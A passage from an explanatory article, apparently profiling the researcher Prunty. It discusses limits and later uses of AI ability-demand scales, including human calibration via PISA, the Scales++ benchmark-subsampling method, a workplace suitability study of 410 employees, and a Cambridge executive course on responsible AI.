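Some of the scores also depend on far fewer questions than others. In the team's published curves, the score for modelling other minds comes from about 340 questions and the one for applied science from about 7,000. The score for modelling other minds is the closest to the intuitive psychology that INTUIT tests, but it is among the scores with the least evidence.

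### Comparing the levels with people

The largest limitation is that the authors did not calibrate the levels on people. They meant each level to correspond roughly to a share of the world's population (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*). At least one person in ten should succeed at level 0 and between one in a hundred and one in ten at level 1, with each further level ten times rarer. But this was only a rule of thumb, so levels for different abilities are no easier to compare here than in the workplace study, and a model's highest score is not necessarily its greatest strength by human standards.

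Romero and colleagues, who include Zhou and Hernández-Orallo, tried to correct this. They took people's results on tests such as PISA, an international school assessment, and asked a language model to estimate how the whole world would do, allowing for things like age, schooling and language. They checked the approach by predicting the results of all the test-takers from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made only small errors. But everyone in both groups had taken the tests, so the check is weaker evidence about the many people who never would, whom the extrapolation was meant to cover. After the recalibration, current models scored higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities.

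### Later use of the scales

Researchers outside the project have used the scales to make testing cheaper. Running a large benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so it helps to find a small set of questions that predicts the full score. Earlier methods choose these questions using previous models' results, and one method needed results from 319 models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o to rate each question on 16 of the scales. The researchers grouped questions with similar demands, tested a new model on one question from each group, and estimated its full score from the results.

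The method's estimates were off by 3.2 per cent on average when it used 0.25 per cent of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, they were off by 2.9 per cent with 2 per cent of the questions. The method also cut the cost of choosing the questions by a factor of more than 18. It works whether or not the scales measure the abilities they are named after, as long as questions with similar ratings tend to be similarly hard for a given model.

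### Present posts

Prunty is still a Research Associate in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) lists them as an Affiliated Fellow. Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke lead CAPAIBLE, a laboratory that studies the cognitive abilities of AI systems. According to CHIA's *Cognitive AI*, the lab's work includes the Future of Skills Project, which matches what AI can do to what jobs require. Prunty's workplace study, which Hernández-Orallo and Cheke co-authored, has the same aim.

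For that study, 410 employees in six occupational fields rated how important each ability was to their work. Prunty and colleagues did not ask them to predict what AI could do, because such predictions are unreliable and soon out of date, whereas people know what their own jobs involve. Ideally, the researchers would have assigned demand levels to the employees' tasks, as ADeLe does with test questions, but employees would then have had to rate their work one task at a time.

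An employee may say that memory is essential to a task that requires very little of it. So the study's suitability scores show whether a model is strong in the abilities that matter most for a task, but cannot show whether it is strong enough to do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which uses of AI to try first. They also found that different workplace activities rely on much the same core abilities, so the ratings may do little to distinguish tasks that suit a model from tasks that don't.

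Prunty also helps teach Responsible AI for Leaders, a six-week online course for executives on Cambridge Advance Online. It takes four to six hours a week, costs about $3,000, and ends with each student writing an AI plan for their own organisation. The University of Cambridge lists nine people as course leads, including Prunty and Hernández-Orallo, but also refers to a single academic lead and to convenors who helped shape each module. Prunty is probably a convenor. The course page does not list who worked on which module, but the last two, on AI in the workplace and on whether AI is worth its cost to an organisation, are closest to Prunty's research.
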